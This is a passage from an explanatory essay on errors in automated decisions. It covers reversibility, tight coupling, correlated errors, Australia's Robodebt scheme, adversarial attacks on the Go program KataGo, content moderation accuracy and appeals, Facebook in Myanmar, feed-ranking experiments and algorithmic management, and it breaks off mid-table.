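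For example, a photo storage company's software might find a 50% chance that criminals are using an account. Deleting a criminal account gains 10 units, and deleting an honest customer's only copies of her photographs loses 8. An investigator can find out the truth within a week. If the company deletes the account now, it gains 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average, so deletion looks better than leaving the account alone forever. If it leaves the account open until the investigator reports, any criminals do 2 units of damage in the meantime, and the average gain is 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 4. If it suspends the account until then, it stops any crime at once, but an honest customer suffers a week's inconvenience, a loss of 1. The average gain is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5.

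The gap of 3.5 between deleting and suspending exists only because the company can lift a suspension. Designers can often split an action this way into a reversible step that the software takes alone and a final step that waits for better information. The same reasoning underlies deferral, in which software passes an uncertain case to a person.

Waiting has this kind of value only if someone will learn something in the meantime and act on it. Waiting can also be harder to reverse than acting. For a patient with suspected sepsis, giving an antibiotic that turns out to be unnecessary usually leaves the doctor more options than delaying treatment for six hours.

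### Tight coupling

The time available to correct an error depends heavily on how quickly other steps follow it. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), called a system tightly coupled when each step follows quickly from the last in a fixed order, with little slack and no easy way to pause. A chemical plant is tightly coupled, while a university is loosely coupled because a lecturer who falls ill can reschedule a class without stopping anyone else's. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in tightly coupled systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways, because failures spread faster than operators can understand them.

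Other researchers thought this too gloomy. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd LaPorte and Paula Consolini pointed to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled yet have very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and crews in which junior people can halt an operation. These safeguards are expensive, so their reply offers little reassurance to an organisation that automates to save on staff.

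Automation tends to tighten coupling without anyone intending it. When a file lay in a clerk's tray for a week, someone could still take it out. When software connects a score directly to a payment, a credit record and a letter, nobody has that time to intervene. Designers can restore it by adding a pause before the step that nobody can undo. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on the terms of the loss formula. Suppose it costs 0.05 per decision, or 50,000 for a million decisions. If it raises the share of dosing errors caught in time from 20% to 50%, the loss falls by about 300,000. In the card program, even a pause that led staff to catch every error would reduce the loss by only 900.

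### The same mistake everywhere

At an error rate of 1%, a million independent decisions will produce about 10,000 errors, and the total will almost always be within a few hundred of that. If there is instead a 1% chance that a hidden fault makes every decision wrong, and otherwise every decision is right, the expected number of errors is still 10,000, but the organisation will see either none or a million. An organisation that has staffed its complaints desk for 10,000 errors can't cope with a million.

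Human decision makers also make correlated errors, since they share training, manuals and prejudices. But a hundred clerks still differ in their decisions, and those differences help others spot mistakes. Researchers could show what was wrong with bail decisions in New York partly because lenient and strict judges handled similar cases. They could not have made that comparison if a single program had decided every case. Correlation does have one advantage. Once an organisation finds the fault in a program, it can correct it everywhere at once and identify everyone it affected, whereas retraining a hundred clerks takes longer and never fully succeeds.

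The problem can also spread across organisations when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built from the same parts. This is called algorithmic monoculture. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all three reject one good applicant in a thousand. If they use the same model, all three reject one in ten, and those applicants have no other employer to try, even though no employer has become less accurate.

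*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can also harm employers. In its model, two firms hire in turn from the same candidates, and each can use either a shared algorithm or its own, less accurate, human evaluator. A firm can do better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both use it, the firm that picks second takes the next name on the same flawed list instead of getting a fresh opinion from a separate evaluator. The average quality of the people hired can then be lower than if both firms had kept their human evaluators, even if the algorithm never suddenly breaks down.

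Later work has supported parts of this worry. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether systems that share components concentrate their failures on the same people. Sharing training data reliably had that effect. Building different systems on one large pretrained model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted the model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. An employer who switches supplier may therefore not get an independent opinion.

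The effect on society as a whole is less clear. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), Peng and Garg modelled a market with many firms and applicants. In their model, a shared algorithm led firms to hire somewhat worse candidates, but more applicants got their first choice of employer. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derived a limit on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose when firms selfishly follow common advice, and concluded that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave in markets that fit its model. But because total welfare is summed over everyone, it can stay high even when every firm rejects the same small group of people. Those people lose the usual remedy for a wrong rejection, which is to apply elsewhere.

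### What a clean record proves

An organisation might hope to avoid all this by using only systems that never make a serious error. The difficulty is to show that a system is one of them. If each trial has a probability p of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

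(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) brought this "rule of three" to doctors. If a medical model makes no severe errors in 100 test cases, we can conclude only that its severe error rate is probably below 3%. To support the dosing program's rate of one in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 trials without a failure. To show that the dosing program does no more damage than the card program, the hospital would have to support a rate of about one in 734,000. That would take about 2.2 million trials without a failure, more than twice the number of decisions the program was going to make.

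These figures are also optimistic, because they depend on the trials resembling real use, on somebody recognising a failure if it occurred, and on each trial being a separate piece of evidence. Ten thousand near-copies of one easy case provide little more evidence than a single copy. A software update may change the failure rate, in which case the count of trials has to start again. Engineers of safety-critical machines, who work with target failure rates known as safety integrity levels, therefore rely on more than test runs. Most organisations can show much more easily that they catch errors in time than that errors are very rare.

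### Robodebt

Financial errors should be easy to reverse, because whoever wrongly takes money can return it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, is the best-documented example of how that can fail. Its calculation was a simple division and involved no artificial intelligence.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The welfare department's program took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the period of work on the employer's return, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other half on a benefit that falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$400. If her employer's return gives the whole year as the period of work, the program calculates an income of A$800 in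 every fortnight. It therefore calculates an overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, a debt of A$2,600, although she reported her income correctly.

Officials had previously used averaging only rarely, usually when the recipient agreed that it matched their real income. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compliance officers had examined each file and asked employers for information to find out whether a debt existed. They had reviewed about 20,000 files for each year. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 potential overpayments from three financial years, with as little human involvement as possible. Recipients now had to disprove the averaged figure, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. If they did not, the department raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

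The department had evidence of the fault before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes an internal analysis from 2014 in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff had calculated by hand. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond to the department's attempts to reach them, which triggered averaging. A senior official stopped the written brief on these results from going to the head of the department.

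People noticed the error early and repeatedly. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns in 2016 and wrote to the department's head in January 2017. In March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging alone was an unlawful basis for a debt, but the department neither appealed nor changed its practice. When the Ombudsman investigated that year, officials withheld 2014 legal advice that cast doubt on the method. Managers measured success by reviews completed and money saved, so a false debt counted as a good result if somebody paid it.

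The victims had little means of complaint. For some periods the letters had no phone number and did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme was also tightly coupled. People still on benefits had 28 days to agree to a repayment plan before the department began to deduct money from their payments. The department could also order the tax office and banks to hand over refunds and savings, and software produced the vast majority of those orders. In 2017 the minister restored a manual step before the calculation, but it did not help much because staff were applying the same unlawful method.

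According to the Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later refunded nearly all of what it had collected and wrote off the rest, which reversed the error on paper.

But people had lived for years with debts they did not owe. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them. It knew of a third death that appeared to result from a letter and was confident there had been others. Refunds could not undo these deaths, or the illness and lost trust.

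The government settled a class action for about A$112 million in 2021. After the Commission uncovered what officials knew, the claimants reopened the case, and in June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. He wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering. SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants, so compensation averages at most A$3,800 each. Most claimants can choose between an individual assessment and a fixed sum of A$1,000 or A$1,750. A new category covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a false debt contributed to the death of someone close to them. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

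The scheme also lost money. Cabinet had approved it as the main part of a package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the prime minister read out the Commission's estimate that it cost A$971 million to run and wind up and saved A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million before the second settlement.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) mainly criticised people, since ministers and officials were responsible for the scheme and for misleading the Ombudsman. Automation increased the scale and removed the officers who used to check whether a debt was real. With those officers in place, a bad instruction from above would have produced thousands of doubtful debts a year, and a phone call to an employer would have stopped many of them. The Commission recommended a clear path to review for anyone affected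 by an automated decision, publication of the rules and algorithms, a body to audit such systems, and no recovery of a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows it. That last proposal is the cheapest, and it would have left time to correct the error for everyone who managed to object.

### Compared with what

We should compare the system with what would happen without it. Human officials also make errors that nobody catches, and their slowness also does harm, so none of this shows that people should decide instead.

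*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) reviews the results of a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest households. The programme missed 53% of the rural households it should have reached, but the government's other options, which chose people by region, would have missed 55% to 67%. None of 42 poverty programmes in 25 countries missed fewer than 44%. A survey-based test of household means would have missed only about 37% in Togo, but it required a national register that the country did not have. Phone data were slightly better than the options Togo had at the time but a poor substitute for a test using a register, and someone who compares a system only with bad existing practice may never build that register.

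The comparison also has to cover the whole loss formula, not just the error rate. Suppose an office's staff make errors in 2% of a million cases and catch 90% of them in time, with r = 1 and h = 100. The loss is 20,000 × (0.9 + 10) = 218,000. A program halves the error rate to 1%, but the staff who used to notice mistakes have gone, and the office now catches only 70%. The loss is 10,000 × (0.7 + 30) = 307,000, so the more accurate system does more harm. But if the staff took three weeks over each case, the program answers at once, and the wait harmed each applicant by 0.2 on average, the loss under the old arrangement rises to 418,000 and the program does less harm. Arguments about automation often depend on how many errors people used to catch and how much harm the wait did, and few organisations measure either before they switch.

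Robodebt still fails by this standard, because the practice it replaced was slower but much less harmful. For aid, Nowak proposes that software may build a queue for human review but may never reject anyone on its own. This rule prevents the error that is hardest to recover from, in which a household gets nothing and never learns why. It works less well when the money runs out before reaching everyone in the queue, because the households at the bottom also get nothing and have no decision to appeal.

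## Games and social media

A Go program can lose a million games without hurting anyone. After each loss, it starts again from an empty board and uses the lost game as training data. Very few decisions outside games allow this, so developers try to create similar conditions for real tasks. Social media companies rely on a similar, though less complete, tolerance for error. They make billions of small choices about which posts to show and which to take down, and most wrong choices waste a second of a user's time.

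### Learning from lost games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. KataGo contains a neural network, which is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers. The network's two main outputs for any position are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo uses both to search through possible continuations before it moves, and the search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.

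At every turn, the program saves the position and the share of the search that went into each possible move. When the game ends, it labels each saved position with the result. Training then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search shares and its estimate of winning closer to the actual result. The improved network plays the next batch of games, with its search starting from better guesses, and the cycle repeats.

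AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind published in 2017, used a simple version of this. Leaving out a small term that stops the network's numbers from growing too large, its training reduced the following quantity for each saved position:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × ln p(a).

Here z is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. For each possible move a, π(a) is the share of the search spent on that move and p(a) is the probability the network gave it. If the network predicted a fairly good result for White (v = 0.4) and White lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96, compared with 0.36 if White had won. An unexpected defeat therefore changes the network more than an expected win. Because the same program plays both colours, it trains on a defeat in every game. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, then won all 100 games against the version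 of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

When a program loses a board game, the loss leaves only data, the rules determine the winner immediately, and the next game starts from the same position. The unrepaired harm h in the loss formula for errors is therefore zero, so developers can tolerate any error rate. A program could not safely learn to prescribe drugs this way, because a patient harmed by a wrong prescription cannot always be restored to health.

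### A superhuman program's blind spot

Wang and colleagues looked for a way to beat KataGo without playing Go well. They trained an adversary program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not read or change the network's internal numbers. It began with random play against an early version of KataGo and moved to stronger versions as it improved.

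The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while the result was still open and repeated the attack, and the adversary found a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring soon enough and loses all of it.

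The ring attack won all 1,048 test games against KataGo playing without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million. Yet most amateurs can beat the program that plays the ring attack. Human experts have learned the attack and can use it without a computer's help to consistently beat KataGo and other superhuman Go programs.

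Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already adopted one of them, starting a small share of self-play games from hand-made ring positions. The resulting versions defended well against the original adversary, but a retrained adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A different adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, which was using a lower but still superhuman search setting. This adversary used an unrelated trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

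For the second defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, still won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting. The researchers also built a professional-level program on a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat that too. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake.

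KataGo's training games tested it extensively, but always against the same kind of opponent. A high average score is therefore weak evidence of how a system will handle cases chosen to make it fail. This matters less for a program that reads X-rays, because patients are not trying to fool it. Fraudsters and spammers do look for weaknesses, and once one finds a trick, others can copy it.

### Simulation and shadow running

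A simulator lets a system fail at a real task and start again, much as it can in Go. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system called Swift to fly a small racing drone. The simulated drone could crash as often as necessary, and training took less than an hour on one computer. The researchers used a few real flights to correct the simulator where its physics and camera images differed from reality. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

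Some of Swift's weaknesses came from this training. A crash in the simulator ended the run, so Swift never learned to recover from one, whereas a human pilot who hits something can often still finish the race. Swift could also fail if the track looked different from the one in training, such as when the light had changed. KataGo had a blind spot even though a simulated game of Go is identical to a real one. A simulator of patients or pedestrians must imitate people as well as physics. Its simulated people do only what a designer wrote or what past data contain, so it is least reliable in the unusual situations that engineers most want an AI to practise.

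In shadow running, a system makes decisions about real cases but nobody carries them out. A bank might let a new fraud model score every payment for a month while the old model continues to block cards. If the new model would have blocked an honest customer, the bank finds out and the customer never notices. Shadow running uses real cases instead of a simulator's invented ones, but it cannot show what the new decisions would have led to. The bank does not learn whether the payments the old model blocked were honest, which is the selective-labels problem again. It also cannot see how thieves would adapt to the new model, because that model has not stopped any of them yet.

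Recommendation systems have a partial solution. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-Bandit-Based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011) tests new programs on records from Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen the featured story at random for some visitors. The test keeps only the visits in which the new program would have picked the story the visitor actually saw. The share of clicks in those visits estimates how the program would do in live use. With 20 stories to choose from, about one visit in 20 can be used. The method works only if somebody has already tried every option at random, which is harmless with headlines but unacceptable with drug doses. In this form it also measures only the next click, not the effect of a program choosing what a person reads for months.

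### How a feed ranks posts

A social media feed learns in a cycle much like self-play, but from live users. For each user, the platform starts with a pool of candidate posts and data on who wrote them, what they contain and how the user has reacted to similar ones. A model predicts the user's reactions to each post, and the platform combines these predictions into a score. It shows the highest-scoring posts first, records what the user does and trains the model further on those records. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), platforms mostly choose posts that they predict will produce views, clicks, watch time and other engagement.

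Twitter, now X, published an example of such a score in 2023. It multiplied the probability of each reaction by a weight, which reflected the company's judgement of what that reaction was worth, and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report to the moderators −369. Suppose a holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Ignoring other reactions, it scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185. An insulting political post with a 4% chance of each scores 0.02 + 0.54 = 0.56 and appears higher, although fewer people will like it. If the model also predicts a 0.2% chance that the user reports the insult, its score falls by 0.738 and the photo appears higher.

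Errors in ranking social media posts are hard to define. A model may correctly predict that a user will reply to a post, but she may reply because it made her furious. Users also have little recourse. They can scroll on, mute an account or, on some platforms, switch to a feed that shows posts from accounts they follow, newest first. Someone whose post ranks low usually cannot tell whether the algorithm buried it or people found it dull. EU law lets users challenge a platform's decision to demote a post for breaking its rules, but this right covers moderation, not ordinary ranking.

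### How platforms remove posts

Whether to remove a post has a more definite right answer, because the platform has written rules. A model estimates the probability that the post breaks a particular rule, using its text, images and sound, the account's history, and any reports from users. The platform can remove the post at once if the probability is above a high threshold, and it can send less certain cases to a human moderator, which is a form of deferral. The post's author receives a notice and can complain to the platform.

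The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, requires a "statement of reasons" for each such restriction and collects these statements in a public database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million of them from eight large platforms in the second half of 2025. In TikTok's statements, 91% of decisions were fully automated. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

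Other platforms' figures are harder to interpret. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automatic moderation in their own transparency reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual but dated them to the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. YouTube reported about 30 million removals of users' content on its own initiative but entered only 170,000 in the database. The law has produced a lot of data but not yet a reliable count of fully automated decisions.

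Platforms also have to report how accurate their automated systems are. Precision is the share of removed posts that really broke the rules, so it falls with false positives. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught, so it falls with false negatives. These are some of the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected:

| Platform | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
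| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' posts | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook also reported 100% accuracy, but its system could still miss nearly half of all violations. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break the rules. With Facebook's precision and recall, the system removes 520 of them, misses 480 and wrongly removes about 22 other posts. It therefore classifies about 99.95% of the million posts correctly, which rounds to 100%. YouTube's recall for users' posts would mean that its system catches one or two violations in a thousand. YouTube may be measuring something different from the other companies, so the table is a poor basis for ranking platforms.

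Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that the precision of its enforcement worldwide was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta also said that mistaken removals were fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. But users published hundreds of billions of posts that quarter, and that rate allows up to 100 million mistaken removals per hundred billion posts. By mid-2026 precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

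Meta's reviewers produce these figures by rechecking a sample of removed content. Meta's *Precision* (2025) acknowledges that these reviewers also make mistakes, and the measure does not yet cover every kind of enforcement. The average also hides short spikes in errors. In late 2025 a software bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period", an example of correlated error.

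### Appeals and reversals

Between October and December 2025, TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide and later restored 8.4 million, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The true error rate may well be higher, because some people never complain when TikTok removes their videos.

Users who do complain often succeed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the reports of very large platforms for the second half of 2025 and finds that 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints (39%) led to full or partial reversals. The platforms supplied these numbers themselves, and a few companies dominate the total.

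A platform can reverse 40% of the removals that users appeal even when only 10% of all its removals are wrong. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. If half of the 100 users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 75 of the other 900, the platform receives 125 appeals and should reverse 50, or 40%. The system is 90% precise, as Meta says its own is, but half the mistakes go uncorrected. Users can also find it difficult to learn why a post was removed. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites an earlier finding that most statements in the EU database merely mention a breach of the platform's terms.

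Users in the EU can take a dispute to an independent body as well. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the twelve months to March 2026, when the centre made more than 10,200 decisions. It could examine the content in nearly 3,000 of them, and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. It overturned 52% of decisions to remove a post and 63% of decisions to leave up a post that someone had reported. The centre hears only disputed cases, so these rates are not typical of moderation either. They do show that platforms make both kinds of error, and that raising the threshold for automated removal would reduce wrongful removals but leave up more posts that should be removed.

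In the other 72% of the centre's decisions, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre found for the user by default. Nobody has examined the case in these rulings, and the centre's decisions are not binding. Decisions took 65 days on average, which may be soon enough for a photographer who wants a picture restored but is too late for a post about next week's election.

### Accounts banned by mistake

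Losing an account is much worse than losing a post. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that tens of thousands of people complained in 2025 that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram or Facebook, often for supposed child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC. TechRound reports that they had lost years of photos, business pages and contact lists, and that some feared a visit from the police. Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had wrongly removed some Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem. It restored several accounts after the BBC asked about them, but most users don't have that option.

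The cases continued in 2026, and The Next Web (2026) describes five that the New York Times had asked Meta about. After hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, Meta banned them for alleged child exploitation material. Meta replied that its older tools had made all five bans and that newer AI was reducing mistakes. Meta's rising precision on Instagram fits that claim, but precision is an average over pieces of content and doesn't measure how many innocent people lost their accounts. Counting complaints doesn't give that number either, because some of the people who complain will have broken the rules.

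The threshold rule helps explain why such bans happen. Suppose a company considers a missed child abuser 999 times as bad as a wrongful ban. It should then ban an account whenever the probability of abuse exceeds 1 / (1 + 999) = 0.1%, even though nearly everyone just above that threshold is innocent. The low threshold is less of a problem than the immediate, lasting ban attached to it. As in the photo storage example, suspending the account until a trained person examines the evidence would protect children about as quickly and make most mistakes recoverable.

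Outside review has so far done little for banned users. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150. The centre overturned the suspension in 35% of those cases. It also cannot review cases involving hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it cannot help users falsely accused over such material, the most damaging accusation.

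### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. In 2018 a United Nations fact-finding mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where most users took it to be the internet. The mission described the company's response as slow and ineffective.

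The mission had itself tested Facebook's reporting system. A post called a human rights defender a traitor for supposedly cooperating with the mission, and commenters called for his death. The investigators reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that it broke no rule. The post was removed weeks later, after they had turned to a contact at the company, and months afterwards at least 16 copies were still circulating. Facebook had few people who could judge such posts. A Reuters investigation, *Why Facebook Is Losing the War on Hate Speech in Myanmar* (2018), found that in early 2015 only two of Facebook's reviewers spoke Burmese.

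Facebook commissioned its own assessment from the consultancy BSR, which also reported in 2018. BSR found that people had used the platform to spread hate and incite violence, and recommended stricter enforcement, more work with local groups and regular data releases. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough before that year. It had banned the army's commander-in-chief in August 2018, a year after the mass flight began.

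These findings are strong evidence that both people and software missed posts that should have been removed, but weaker evidence about the effects of ranking. Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's algorithms had amplified the hatred, but the UN mission said that the extent to which posts had led to violence still needed independent study. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures for the country. The army might have attacked the Rohingya even without Facebook. But the missed posts included calls to kill, so nobody can call errors on social media harmless in general.

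### Experiments with feeds

Researchers can measure some effects of ranking by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave one group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts from the feeds of another group, and showed a third group less content from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes, although the chronological feed considerably changed what people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms.

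Later studies did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), published in *Science* in 2025, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds. This changed affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other, by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That is roughly as much as it had changed in the United States over three years. But the researchers took their final measurement the day after the experiment ended and did not test whether the effect lasted.

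Stray and colleagues ran a longer test, from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group kept the normal ranking. The others received one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties or one that added reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap in feelings between the parties by about 1.5 degrees and reduced polarisation on the study's overall index by 0.03 standard deviations, a very small amount. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence.

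The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because people who post would then have a reason to write differently. That is plausible but untested. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) offers some support. It analysed a whole online debate and found that a chronological feed made the debate less segregated, because users spread their attention more evenly over the leading accounts they already followed. An experiment that changes the feeds of only scattered individuals cannot detect this.

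Such experiments are also poorly suited to detecting rare, severe harm. If a post calling for violence reached ten million people and moved one in 100,000 to act, it would produce 100 attackers. A sample of 9,386 people would probably include none of them, and the average attitude would hardly change. The null results are good evidence that ordinary changes to ranking do not quickly transform most Americans' politics, but they do not contradict the findings from Myanmar.

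*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised the tendency to choose Republican policy priorities by 4.7 percentage points and the share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points. Neither affective polarisation nor party loyalty changed significantly. Among people already used to the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

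The two groups differed from the start, since a quarter of the participants had chosen the chronological feed over the default, and that may explain part of the asymmetry. But the researchers also found a likely mechanism. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. This would also help explain why giving some of Meta's users a chronological feed in 2020, which switched the algorithm off but never on, had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. If a platform restores an earlier ranking formula, its users will still follow the accounts they found in the meantime.

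## Managing workers and running a business

Algorithmic management is software that wholly or partly performs managers' tasks, such as instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. It ranges from a program that fills shifts to an AI agent that runs a shop and hires the staff. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms made it familiar, and warehouses, call centres, hospitals and offices now use it too. Workers can't opt out of it as easily as someone can close a social media app, because a warehouse worker who refuses her assigned shifts risks her job.

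### A manager's tasks

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | How a mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Applications, test answers, interviews | A score, a shortlist or a rejection | A bad hire leaves or works poorly; nobody sees the good applicant who got away |
| Scheduling | Expected demand, contracts, availability | A rota | Staff object or queues form, usually within days |
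| Instructing | Orders, stock, locations, traffic | The next task or route | The worker finds an empty shelf or a closed road |
| Monitoring | Log-ins, scans, location, calls | A record or an alert | The worker disputes the record, if she can see it |
| Rating | Output, speed, customers' scores | A grade or rank | The worker sees an odd grade but seldom the reason |
| Disciplining | Targets, ratings, absences | A warning, a deduction or a suspension | The worker objects and needs the data to prove it |
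| Dismissing | Past warnings, fraud alerts | A dismissal or a closed account | The worker appeals or sues, without pay |

Mistakes get harder to correct further down the table, partly because each task supplies data to the next. If a warehouse scanner loses its connection for twenty minutes, the monitoring software records idle time, the rating software turns that into a low hourly rate, and the disciplinary software issues a warning. A supervisor standing nearby could have corrected the record in a minute. If a third warning triggers a dismissal two months later, the worker has to prove that a gap in old data came from a faulty scanner.

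She can do this only if she knows the software exists. In *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament, De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025) note that many managers believe their staff know about such software, while surveys of workers suggest that a substantial number do not.

Software can also do harm without making any factual mistake. De Micheli and colleagues mention a Swedish transport company whose scheduling system optimised pick-ups and drop-offs without accounting for the drivers' need to eat and use a toilet. Its predictions of travel time may have been excellent, and checking their accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the designers had left the drivers' needs out of what the system was meant to optimise.

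### How common it is

OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 kinds of tool. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. These are the shares of managers whose firms had at least one tool of each type:

| | Any tool | Instructing | Monitoring | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
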